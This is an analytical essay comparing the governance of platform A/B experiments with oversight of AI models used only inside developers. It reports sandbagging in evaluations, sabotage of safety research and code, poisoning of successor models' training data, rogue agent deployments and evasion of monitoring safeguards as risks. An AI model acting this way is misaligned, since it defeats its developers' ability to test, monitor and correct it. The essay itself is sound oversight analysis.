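# What the governance of online platform experiments teaches about overseeing AI models used only inside companies

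## Platform experiments and internal AI models: the background

Large online platforms routinely test product changes on their users. A search engine tries a new ranking rule on some visitors, a social network sends some members fewer notifications, and each company keeps whichever version does better on the measures it cares about. Users seldom know they are in a test, and for two decades the companies have mostly written the rules for these tests themselves.

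Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) now use their strongest models internally, on their own code and research, often before anyone else can use them and sometimes with no plan to release them. Outsiders can barely see this practice, and nobody has much experience overseeing it. Platform experiments, by contrast, have a history that includes failures and a long debate about who should have overseen them.

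### How an A/B test works

Most platform experiments are A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product so that the company can compare outcomes. Suppose a shopping site wants to know whether a reworded button attracts more clicks. The team first picks a metric, in this case the share of users who click at least once. Software then assigns each user at random to the old button (group A, the control) or the new one (group B, the treatment). In large groups, random assignment evens out age, country, device and other differences, including those nobody measured. If the groups then behave differently, the cause is either the button or chance, so the team assesses how plausibly chance could explain the difference.

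Take a million users in each group. In group A 10.0% of them click, which is 100,000 people, and in group B 10.1%, or 101,000. The standard error gives the typical size of the gap that chance alone would open between two such groups. For two click rates p_A and p_B, with n users in each group, the formula is

SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ]

Here the standard error is √[(0.100 × 0.900 + 0.101 × 0.899)/1,000,000], or about 0.0004, which is 0.04 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.1 points is therefore a little over two standard errors. If the buttons were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur in about two of every hundred tests. Because that is below the usual threshold of five in a hundred, the team counts the difference as real. The size of the difference is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.18 points.

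With 10,000 users in each group, the standard error would be ten times larger, about 0.4 points, and the same gap would be too small to distinguish from chance. So only companies with very large audiences can detect effects this small. Small effects also add up at these companies, since a tenth of a point across a billion users is a million people doing something they would not otherwise have done.

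Small effects are also normal. Twitter wrote in 2015 that the large majority of its experiments moved its metrics barely or not at all, and that moving a core metric by a few percentage points counted as an exceptional success. A single test could collect hundreds of metrics, enough to support almost any explanation afterward, so the company required experimenters to name in advance the metrics they expected to move.

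*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with people from 15 platforms, estimates that any platform with over ten million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. The public figures it collects include about 100,000 a year at Microsoft and "hundreds of thousands" at Meta. These counts depend on what a company calls an experiment. Google reports over 700,000 for its search engine in 2023, but only 16,871 were "live traffic" experiments, which reach people who are actually searching. Most tests are also routine, and Microsoft runs them on everything down to the smallest bug fixes. Still, 100,000 a year is about 270 a day, and any proposal to have a committee read each one has to account for that volume.

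A few of these experiments are more interesting. Sigerson and colleagues cite a test in which Bing, Microsoft's search engine, deliberately gave some users worse results. Those users worked harder to finish the same searches, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, including fewer against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, so an ordinary test of that change would have shown a gain in activity and missed the later decline. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, but acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence.

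### Review of research on people

A university psychologist who wanted to give people worse search results to see how they reacted would normally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. The researcher submits a plan describing who will take part, what will happen to them, what could go wrong, and how they will learn about the study and agree to it. The board can approve the plan, demand changes or refuse, and it can later suspend a study that turns out to be harmful. In the United States, at least one member must come from outside the institution and at least one must be a non-scientist. Companies testing their own products usually don't need this approval, because the Common Rule, the federal regulation that requires IRB review, mainly covers research that the government funds or conducts.

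IRBs rest on three principles, which a US national commission set out in the Belmont Report of 1979. The commission was created largely because of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease.

- **Respect for persons** means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and giving extra protection to those who are less able to. In practice it requires informed consent, which is agreement from someone who knows what the researchers will do and can refuse.
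- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm, and making the likely benefits as large and the risks as small as possible. A board applies it by weighing the one against the other.
- **Justice** concerns who carries the risks and who gets the benefits. At Tuskegee poor Black men carried the risks, and any knowledge gained was for everyone else.

The usual A/B test goes through nothing like this. Twitter's nearest equivalent in 2015 was a group of "Experiment Shepherds", experienced engineers and data scientists who reviewed the hypothesis and metrics. Teams could skip this review, and the shepherds' recommendations were non-binding. They checked whether the experiment would give a sound answer, not whether users would mind it.

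### What internal deployment means

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition and stresses that the system is in operation, performing tasks and creating value for its developer.

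Internal deployment begins when a company starts to rely on a model's output, for instance when an engineer asks the model to fix a fault in the company's software and then uses the fix. This reliance separates internal deployment from the other stages in a model's life. During training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its performance improves. During evaluation, staff test the model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. Release gives customers or the public access. Internal deployment can start weeks before a release and continue long after it. A model that the developer never intends to release is an internal-only model.

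In practice the stages overlap. A model used inside an AI company may write the code that trains its successor or start the training run itself, so the same work can be both the deployment of one model and the training of another. Kwon and Casper also point out that customers push a company towards stable versions and fixed release dates, and that this pressure is missing for internal use. Staff can keep adjusting an internal model and connecting it to other systems without ever reaching a point that would naturally prompt a new assessment.

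Their paper contrasts internal with public use in several respects, starting with safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and put content filters around them, whereas staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Developers have a sensible reason for this, since the users are employees and refusals get in the way of research. But the internal version can then pose quite different risks from the public one, even when both come from the same underlying model.

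Internal systems also have wider access. Unlike a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers, an internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, with few people watching the exchange. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions, so one person could make it cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly worded prompt. The tasks given to internal systems are also more important. Kwon and Casper list AI research, business strategy based on confidential information, and the analysis of detailed data on users' behavior.

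The absence of outside users may be the largest difference for oversight. When a public model misbehaves, customers complain, researchers probe it, and journalists and rivals draw attention to the problem. A purely internal model does not get this outside scrutiny, and regulators mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug trials, where companies must hand over their protocols and results before and during testing.

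"Fewer safeguards" needs some qualification, because a company can also watch its own systems more closely than it could watch its customers. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps). About 30,000 agents were at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated screen checked every action before it went ahead. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second layer of monitoring reviews finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so most pressing to a human reviewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news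 report. This is real supervision, but AI does almost all of it, and the number of blocked actions doesn't measure how many bad ones got through.

### How things stand in late 2026

AI now does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. In its autumn 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude made over 90% of the contributions to its code in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026).

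Anthropic concedes that code is an awkward measure of progress. HotHardware reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that the company thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated what the eightfold rise meant for research. Assuming that each line of code is as good as the lines people wrote before 2025, and under standard economic assumptions, every model Kwa tried implied that a researcher's output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that the filing put code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. The two multiples may not measure quite the same thing, but so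 large a jump in one quarter is hard to explain by a difference in counting alone.

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its overall AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the estimate of Claude's contribution depends on Claude's own judgment. Outsiders cannot check the estimate without access to the same logs, though it may well be about right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*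 similarly says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced the 26% figure, came with a plan to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data.

Increasingly, the public cannot use the models that do this work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news outlet Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources say that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that internal tests found these models difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for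 internal use only. Some think the control problem is fixable, and some would stop training new models altogether.

The sources are anonymous, and people frightened enough to call a reporter may not speak for their colleagues. However, there is public evidence of the gap between internal and public models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also says unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data.

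That hack shows why it is a mistake to treat internal use as the cautious option. Withholding a model keeps it away from customers who might misuse it, but doesn't limit what the model can reach from inside the company's network. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed internal use directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models.

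Which of the rules and habits that developed around platform experiments did enough good to be worth copying? Would they still work inside an AI company, where the most powerful system has no outside users to notice when something goes wrong?

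## Whether the two cases are alike enough to compare

No published work seems to compare platform experiments with internal AI models from end to end. The pieces exist, though, in separate writing about each, and together they make an argument like this:

1. A company does something consequential that outsiders cannot observe without its help.
2. The same company profits from the activity and judges whether it is acceptable.
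3. On platforms, this combination led to recognizable failures.
4. The combination is also present when AI companies use their own models internally.

If all this is true, similar failures are likely inside AI companies, and remedies that worked on platforms may help there. The first claim is easier to defend than the second, because two problems can share a cause and still need different remedies.

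### Testing the premises

Platform users can see the product but not the experiment. Someone whose feed changes can't tell whether everyone's feed changed, or what the company was measuring. Linnet Taylor's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes large-scale experiments as often invisible to their subjects and calls generative AI an extreme case, with no formal mechanism for considering harm. Taylor is writing about public products. Outsiders know even less about internal models, as Kwon and Casper point out.

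Even invited outsiders can pass on only part of what they learn. Anthropic gave METR non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, but the public did not see most of the evidence for those conclusions.

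The premise that companies judge themselves also holds up fairly well. A platform chooses the metric, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough to ship. An AI company writes its own risk report, which presents an argument and evidence about the dangers of its models and their internal use. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey about model use, which METR thought revealed little about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed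 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Both disagreements are in the direction that suits the company. But two reports are too few to establish a tendency, and both come from a single developer that let outsiders check its work.

AI companies also have an incentive to judge honestly, which platforms often lack. An agent that corrupts its developer's code hurts the developer, whereas a misleading button can earn a platform money for years. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that finding a worrying use early lets a company fix it before it becomes a serious incident. The paper cites David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But this incentive covers only the harm that the company itself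 would bear.

The claim that platforms failed is the most disputed of the four. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, describes companies that used internal research to favor engagement over users' well-being, and safeguards that repeatedly did not work as intended. Evidence came out gradually, through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. A New Mexico case ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and in a California case Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* gives an example closer to experiments, in which the US Federal Trade Commission used A/B tests by Credit Karma, a personal finance company, as evidence against the company.

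On the other side, *Some Ways Forward* (2025), a chapter of the book *Killing the Messenger*, argues that many criticisms of social media are flawed or exaggerated. JCOTS concedes that the science is unsettled, citing a 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies that found a small negative correlation between digital technology and adolescents' well-being in a field full of weak research. However, the argument from platforms can work even if social media didn't make teenagers unhappy on average. It needs only cases in which a company learned something important from its own research or tests and outsiders found out late, and there are such cases.

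The known scandals don't show how common harmful platform experiments are. Platforms run a great many tests, and the public has heard of very few bad ones. Perhaps nearly all the tests are harmless, or perhaps the harmful ones mostly stay hidden. So "similar failures are likely" is too strong if it means that internal models will fail frequently. A safer reading is that when an internal model does cause trouble, outsiders will probably learn of it late, and quite possibly from someone other than the company.

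The best evidence on whether internal AI use fits the pattern is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR work with the strongest models they had in-house, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. Participation was voluntary, and any of the four could have withdrawn partway without the public finding out. METR looked at whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. Internal AI use is therefore consequential, and outsiders learned about it because the companies agreed to let them.

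### Where the cases differ, and which remedies suffer

A platform test can make a billion people very slightly worse off without seriously hurting any of them. The worry about internal models is nearly the reverse, that nothing will go wrong for months and then there will be an incident like the hack of Hugging Face. Such an incident harms third parties, who neither use nor operate the model.

Guardrail metrics, measures that must not worsen beyond a set limit, work for platform experiments because they detect small changes in an average. An average is much less informative about an event that has happened once or never. User consent is also much less useful when nobody knows in advance whom the model might hurt. But individual review is more practical for models, because an AI company introduces far fewer of them than a platform runs experiments. A committee would have to review the decision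 to use a model, since nobody could read every action the model then takes.

Most product tests are easy to reverse, because the company can switch everyone back to the old version. Some internal uses of AI are just as easy to reverse, as when an agent makes a bad edit to a test file and an engineer restores the previous one. Others are harder to reverse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals that its developer did not intend) could manipulate safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code, or poison the training data of its successors. Even after switching off the model, the company might still be running the code it compromised or training the next model on the data it poisoned.

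This weakens any remedy that relies on stopping at the first bad sign. A staged rollout exposes a change to growing groups, with a check before each increase, and it works when the early stages can do only limited damage. Giving a model to ten engineers instead of a thousand doesn't help much if one of the ten connects it to the system that trains new models. The model's access to other systems probably matters more than the number of users. Disclosure after the fact also protects people less, though it can still help other companies avoid the same mistake.

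An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a button on a website works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Stix and colleagues describe how a scheming model, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues unintended goals, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation of dangerous abilities. A reassuring result might then come from a safe model or from one that had recognized the test, and evaluators could not tell which from the score alone.

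Platforms had a milder version of this problem, since people also behave differently when they know someone is watching. They mostly dealt with it by not telling users about the test. AI developers can try something similar by making evaluations look like ordinary work, but more capable models will presumably be harder to fool. So testing before use becomes weaker evidence, and monitoring during use matters more. Publishing details of safeguards also carries a risk that social networks did not face, because, as Charnock and colleagues note, those details could help a misaligned model get around the safeguards.

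People can leave a platform, and the company can notice when they do, even if they didn't know they were in an experiment, as with Bing's deliberately worse search results. A model used only inside a company has no customers to lose, so remedies that rely on pressure from users mostly don't work.

Employees use these models all day, so "no users at all" is a slight overstatement. They can notice odd behavior and report it to a manager, a regulator or a journalist, as the people who talked to Axios did. They can't easily replace the public, because they work for the company, often own part of it, and have signed agreements about what they may say. Still, protecting employees who speak up matters more here than it did on platforms, where users could at least see the finished product.

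Platforms could defend keeping their experiments secret mainly on commercial grounds, and sometimes on grounds of users' privacy. AI companies have those reasons and also security concerns. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that knowing how much computing power a developer devotes to internal models would help outsiders judge how fast AI research is becoming automated. But publishing the full figure could also reveal the developer's strategy, and a sudden rise might push competitors to speed up. They suggest giving the public rough summaries and giving regulators or trusted third parties the details, under confidentiality agreements where necessary.

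Withholding details for security seems sensible, but security is also a convenient reason to give. Anthropic said its redactions to the METR assessment removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. A company would redact much the same material whether it feared a reckless race or wanted to protect its lead. Full public disclosure, which many platform critics wanted, is therefore a weaker remedy for internal models than for platforms. Oversight of internal models depends more on outside assessors that the developer doesn't own, and that can see the unredacted material and have enough freedom to disagree.

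### Reactors, aircraft, pathogens and pesticides

Platforms are an odd place to look for lessons if the law already regulates dangerous products in other industries before they are sold. Stix and colleagues reviewed what US law requires, in several such industries, of a company that possesses or uses a hazardous product before selling it.

| Activity before sale | What the company needs first | Limits and later duties |
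|---|---|---|
| Holding dangerous pathogens or toxins | Registration with the federal health department, plans for security, biosafety and incidents, and a security check by the Attorney General | The rules cover mere possession, whatever the purpose |
| Research on a new chemical | Its own assessment of the health risks, and a warning to everyone who may come into contact with the chemical | Small quantities, for research only |
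| Trial sales of a new chemical | An exemption from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), after showing that the trial poses no unreasonable risk | A maximum quantity, a maximum number of people and a stated duration |
| Tests of a new pesticide | An EPA permit, after submitting earlier toxicity results | The conditions in the permit |
| Test flights of a new aircraft | An experimental certificate from the aviation regulator | A designated area, away from dense population |
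| Running a test reactor | A construction permit and an operating license, each with a safety analysis | Inspections, incident reports and safety tests for certain workers |

Most of what this table describes has no counterpart in the history of platform experiments. A company that wanted to test a new feed did not have to persuade a government agency that the test was safe. The reactor rules are especially relevant because a test reactor is subject to largely the same obligations as one used to generate electricity for sale. By that standard, a developer's decision not to release an AI model would not be a reason to exempt it from oversight.

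Stix and colleagues thought pathogens, chemicals and pesticides were better comparisons than reactors or aircraft, because reactor and aircraft accidents are usually more local, whereas AI incidents could spread quickly and widely and be difficult to remedy. They have a point about the hazard, but the most useful part of reactor regulation may be the inspector, who can be valuable however far an accident spreads. Stix and colleagues also looked at drugs and medical devices, though these weren't central to their comparison. Drug trials have a regulator involved from the start, which platforms lacked.

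The rule for chemical research is closest to current practice at AI companies, since the manufacturer assesses the risk itself. But the manufacturer must file a regular notice with the EPA once quantities are no longer small or it puts the chemical to commercial use beyond research. Anthropic uses tens of thousands of agents internally, which would be hard to call a small quantity.

Stix and colleagues borrow limits on who may use a model, safety documents to share with government, and emergency plans from these industries, but not licensing. Companies would carry out the proposed measures, which begin only when a model crosses a threshold set in advance. Stix and colleagues say this reflects the scope of their work, not a view of where governments should eventually intervene. Even so, the power to refuse permission is the first difference to examine between the older industries, which have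 it, and platforms, which don't.

Licensing is also difficult because it works best on products that stay the same, as a pesticide's compound does, and an internal model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper argue that AI laws have inherited product regulation's assumption that development comes before deployment, with obligations starting when a product enters the market. A developer could get a license for a model and be running something materially different by the time it was inspected.

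Platforms have more to teach here. They changed constantly, and they built routines that keep checking a change while it is live, at software speed. They also wrote most of their own rules, as AI companies now do, and their two decades of experience provide evidence about which voluntary rules companies still follow under pressure from a deadline or a revenue target. The regulation of pathogen laboratories can't provide much evidence on either subject. It would be reasonable to use licensed industries as the model for who may refuse permission, and platforms as the model for how to keep checking. That combination is an inference, and no regulator has yet tried it on internal models.

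### Lessons from social media, and the case against them

People who have worked on social media have given AI companies plenty of advice, mostly about chatbots. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, Carozza and Nossel (2025) write as members of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions. They want chatbot users to be able to object to false or harmful answers and, in severe cases, to reach a human. They also want companies to anticipate and disclose risks, and to consult outside experts who have funding, data and real independence. Their warnings include Elon Musk, who announced a diverse moderation body after buying Twitter and dissolved its existing council two months later, and OpenAI's mental health council, whose advice is non-binding and which has only one member from outside North America.

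Carozza and Nossel credit Meta with accepting meaningful outside oversight. They sit on the body that provides that oversight, which is a reason to discount their praise somewhat. But their point about independence applies to internal models better than anything about content or complaints, because independence doesn't depend on having users.

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws partly on experience with TikTok's safety teams. Vykhrest recommends putting experts from many fields inside safety teams, designing for safety from the start, disclosing problems before they leak, preparing for unintended harm, and involving the people affected. Vykhrest also notes that platforms took years to set up formal information sharing about terrorist content. AI companies could adopt incident sharing for internal models with almost no changes to the practice.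 Involving the people affected is harder when they could be anyone whose computer an agent might reach. Vykhrest acknowledges that the potential harm from AI is "qualitatively different", since these systems decide and act instead of only amplifying what people post.

*Position: Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2025) recommends oversight boards and researcher access, among other measures, partly to counter bias and the perception of bias. These concerns are again mostly about what the public sees. JCOTS is more useful here. Its three lessons are that voluntary commitments were largely ineffective, that scientific evidence alone came too slowly to guide policy, and that a lack of public data delayed intervention. None of these is specific to posts or teenagers, and all would apply to a model used only inside a company.

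Politicians often make the comparison more bluntly. Tech Policy Press quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal telling a hearing that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before its risks became real. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from a Washington technology think tank, attacks this reasoning as a "false equivalency". It says nobody knows whether early regulation would have made social media better, because people still disagree about what better means, with some wanting platforms to remove more speech and others less. It adds that even agreed goals can produce bad laws, and that lawmakers knew less 20 years ago than they do today. In contrast to Blumenthal, R Street Institute's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media* describes legislators rushing out reactive proposals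 that would have been impossible to comply with. Both accounts may be right, since Congress can produce many bad bills without passing a law.

ITIF's objection is a good argument against copying social media policy wholesale, but a weaker one against borrowing from the oversight of experiments. People disagree deeply about what a social network should allow, but hardly anyone thinks an AI company's internal agents should break into other companies' systems. ITIF also asks regulators to start with specific harms that the market handles badly, and harm to outsiders who have no dealings with the developer is a standard example. The warning about unintended consequences still applies. A strict rule for internal models could, for instance, encourage a company to release a model early if the rules for released models were looser.

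Dickinson's *Beyond Social Media Analogues* uses social media laws in Texas and Florida as a case study to argue that social media is too distinctive for courts to handle by analogy with what came before it. AI could easily be even more distinctive. That is a strong objection to importing a whole legal doctrine, but a weaker one to taking a single mechanism, such as a staged rollout, and checking whether the conditions that made it work are present inside an AI company.

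*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that every analogy for AI brings its own logic of governance, and that a bad classification can affect whether the law accounts for concentrated power at all. The platform analogy focuses mostly on protecting users, so someone who followed it too closely might decide that a model without users needs no oversight. Both of the Virginia chatbot bills that JCOTS studied exempt tools for internal use. That exemption is reasonable in bills about companionship and self-harm, but in a general AI law it could exclude a company's most powerful models.

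## What activity triggers review

Every system of oversight needs a trigger, a test that decides whether an activity must be reviewed. Even a strict review has no effect on activities that the test leaves out. The Virginia bills' exemption for internal tools is part of such a test.

### The Common Rule's definition of research

For research on people in the United States, the trigger is in the Common Rule. Under HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the text that the Department of Health and Human Services applies, an institution needs IRB review when four conditions hold, leaving aside a list of exempt categories:

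1. The activity is research, meaning "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".
2. It involves human subjects, who are living people about whom a researcher gathers information by intervening in their lives, interacting with them or using identifiable private records. Manipulating someone's environment for research purposes counts as intervening.
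3. A federal department that has adopted the rule conducts the research, supports it or otherwise regulates it.
4. The institution is "engaged" in the research through its own employees or agents.

A US institution can also promise to apply the rule to all its research, whoever pays, according to HHS's *Assurance Process FAQs*.

An A/B test looks a lot like research under this definition. Changing someone's feed at random manipulates their environment, and comparing two groups is systematic. The test still falls outside the rule when no federal department supports it and the company has made no such promise. The team also wants to know only which version works on its own site, which arguably isn't generalizable knowledge. The rule never defines "generalizable knowledge," and guidance from Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College on the revised rule advises each institution to write its own definition.

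The rule was easier to apply in medicine, where treating a patient and running a trial are usually separate activities. *The emerging ethics divide* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2017) argues that this distinction between research and practice is harder to apply in data science. A platform can use a test to improve its product and later publish the results in a journal.

### IRB laundering

Facebook's emotion study altered what 689,003 people saw in their feeds for a week in 2012. Two of its three authors, Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory, were at Cornell University, which had an institutional review board (IRB). The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on the law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, compares the various accounts of the study. The paper credited all three authors with designing the research, but only Facebook's Adam Kramer with performing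 it and analyzing the data. Cornell said that its researchers had joined the initial discussions, analyzed results and helped write the paper, but never had access to user data. Its IRB concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" and that no review was required.

Cornell was probably right about the rule. Under HHS guidance, an institution generally becomes engaged when its people obtain data about subjects through intervention or interaction, obtain identifiable private information, or obtain consent. The guidance doesn't list designing the experiment. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist who wrote a good deal about the case, agreed that federal policy didn't require a review, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*. The result is still odd, because the university researchers designed the study and then left the manipulation to Facebook, as Schroeder (2016) describes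 in *Why Can't We Be Friends?*

The journal had its own trigger, since it required IRB approval for any study with human participants. Susan Fiske, the editor who handled the paper, said the authors had indicated that their university's board approved the study. Cornell said the board had decided only that it didn't need to review the study. Fiske seems to have mistaken that decision about scope for ethical approval.

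Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls it "IRB laundering" when a regulated institution hands enough of the work to an unregulated one that neither IRB review nor informed consent is required. This gap exists whether or not anyone plans to use it, although the name implies intent. A narrow fix would be to count an institution that designs an experiment as engaged in it.

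Grimmelmann went further, arguing that Facebook had broken a Maryland law that applies the Common Rule to all research in the state, whoever funds it. He said the same of OkCupid, a dating site that had deliberately recommended some poor matches. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* replied that this reading would lead to absurd results, such as requiring a review board for a blog that rotates its headlines to see which gets more clicks, a film studio that surveys a preview audience, or a company that runs a cola taste test.

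Techdirt is right about the headlines, because a platform running 100,000 tests a year could not send each one to a committee. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) also cites a study in which only 6% of IRBs had adequate tools for considering internet research. Techdirt's reply is weaker on the emotion study. It says Facebook wanted to improve its service, not add to general knowledge, but the result was a paper in a scientific journal about how emotions spread between people.

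Facebook may have had both aims, which shows the problem with basing the trigger on purpose. Yarkoni (2014) argues in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that if the experiment began as in-house work and the decision to publish came later, Facebook had no more reason to consult an IRB than it would for any other in-house test. On that view, the same manipulation of the same people may or may not need review, depending on what a few employees intended at the start. Outsiders can't check those intentions, and a company can avoid review altogether by never publishing.

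A platform may change the feed for everyone without asking anybody, but people become suspicious when it tries the change on half its users and measures the effect. *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) calls this reaction the "A/B illusion" and says that for most innovations, no prior regulation requires proof of safety, and none feasibly could. A trigger that applies only to experiments therefore penalizes the company that tries to find out what its product does. *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, also by Meyer, suggests looking instead at the added risk a study imposes, whatever its method.

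Similarly, Polonioli and colleagues would reserve IRBs for tests that involve more than minimal risk. This threshold could use the Common Rule's definition, under which a risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations. That would exempt the headline tests and probably require review of the emotion study. But someone has to estimate the risk to determine whether a test needs review, and inside a company that is likely to be the team that wants to run it.

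### The EU AI Act and a company's own use

The Common Rule is little help in overseeing internal models, since an agent that rewrites a company's code has no human subject. The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes research from practice, but calling an activity research can exempt it from the Act, whereas under the Common Rule it brings review. AI developers therefore have a reason to describe their product work as research, while platforms had a reason to describe their experiments as product work.

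Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment is an open question. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the text clause by clause and concludes that it could cover most internal deployment. The Act applies to companies "putting into service" AI systems in the Union, and Article 3(11) defines this to include supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives its Paris staff an internal coding agent seems to fit this definition. The Act also covers people and organizations in the Union who use a system under their own authority, and foreign companies whose systems' output is used there.

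The provision on output would close a gap like the Cornell one. Cornell's researchers received results from an experiment that Facebook had run, and receiving them didn't make Cornell engaged in the research. If a developer ran a research system only in California and sent its findings to staff in Europe, the use of those findings could be enough to bring the system under the Act.

The case against coverage is stronger for models than for systems. In the Act's terms, a system is a model plus the software and tools that let it do things. The Act covers systems once a company puts them into service or places them on the market, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market, which doesn't sound like internal use. Pistillo's best answer relies on Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory text, which guides interpretation. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the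 market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal agent with access to code and computers is normally such a system.

Under the same recital, however, the obligations for models do not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this in a footnote, but it may be the developers' best argument. A model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot looks essential to providing it. A model that suggests experiments for a successor two years away is harder to call essential, although this use may be more dangerous.

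Pistillo also argues on practical grounds that if general-purpose models fell outside the Act when used internally, the law would cover a company's weaker, specialized internal tools but not its most capable ones. That would be a strange result, though Pistillo concedes it might be consistent with the lighter duties the Act places on general-purpose models.

Two exclusions for research then narrow whatever coverage there is:

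- **Article 2(6)** exempts systems and models that a company has "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their only purpose.
- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service.

The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on what counts as scientific research. The Act contrasts scientific with product-oriented research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates the two by scale and purpose. Under that regulation, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a factory process. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior would be exempt,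 but a model that makes training runs use their chips more efficiently would not.

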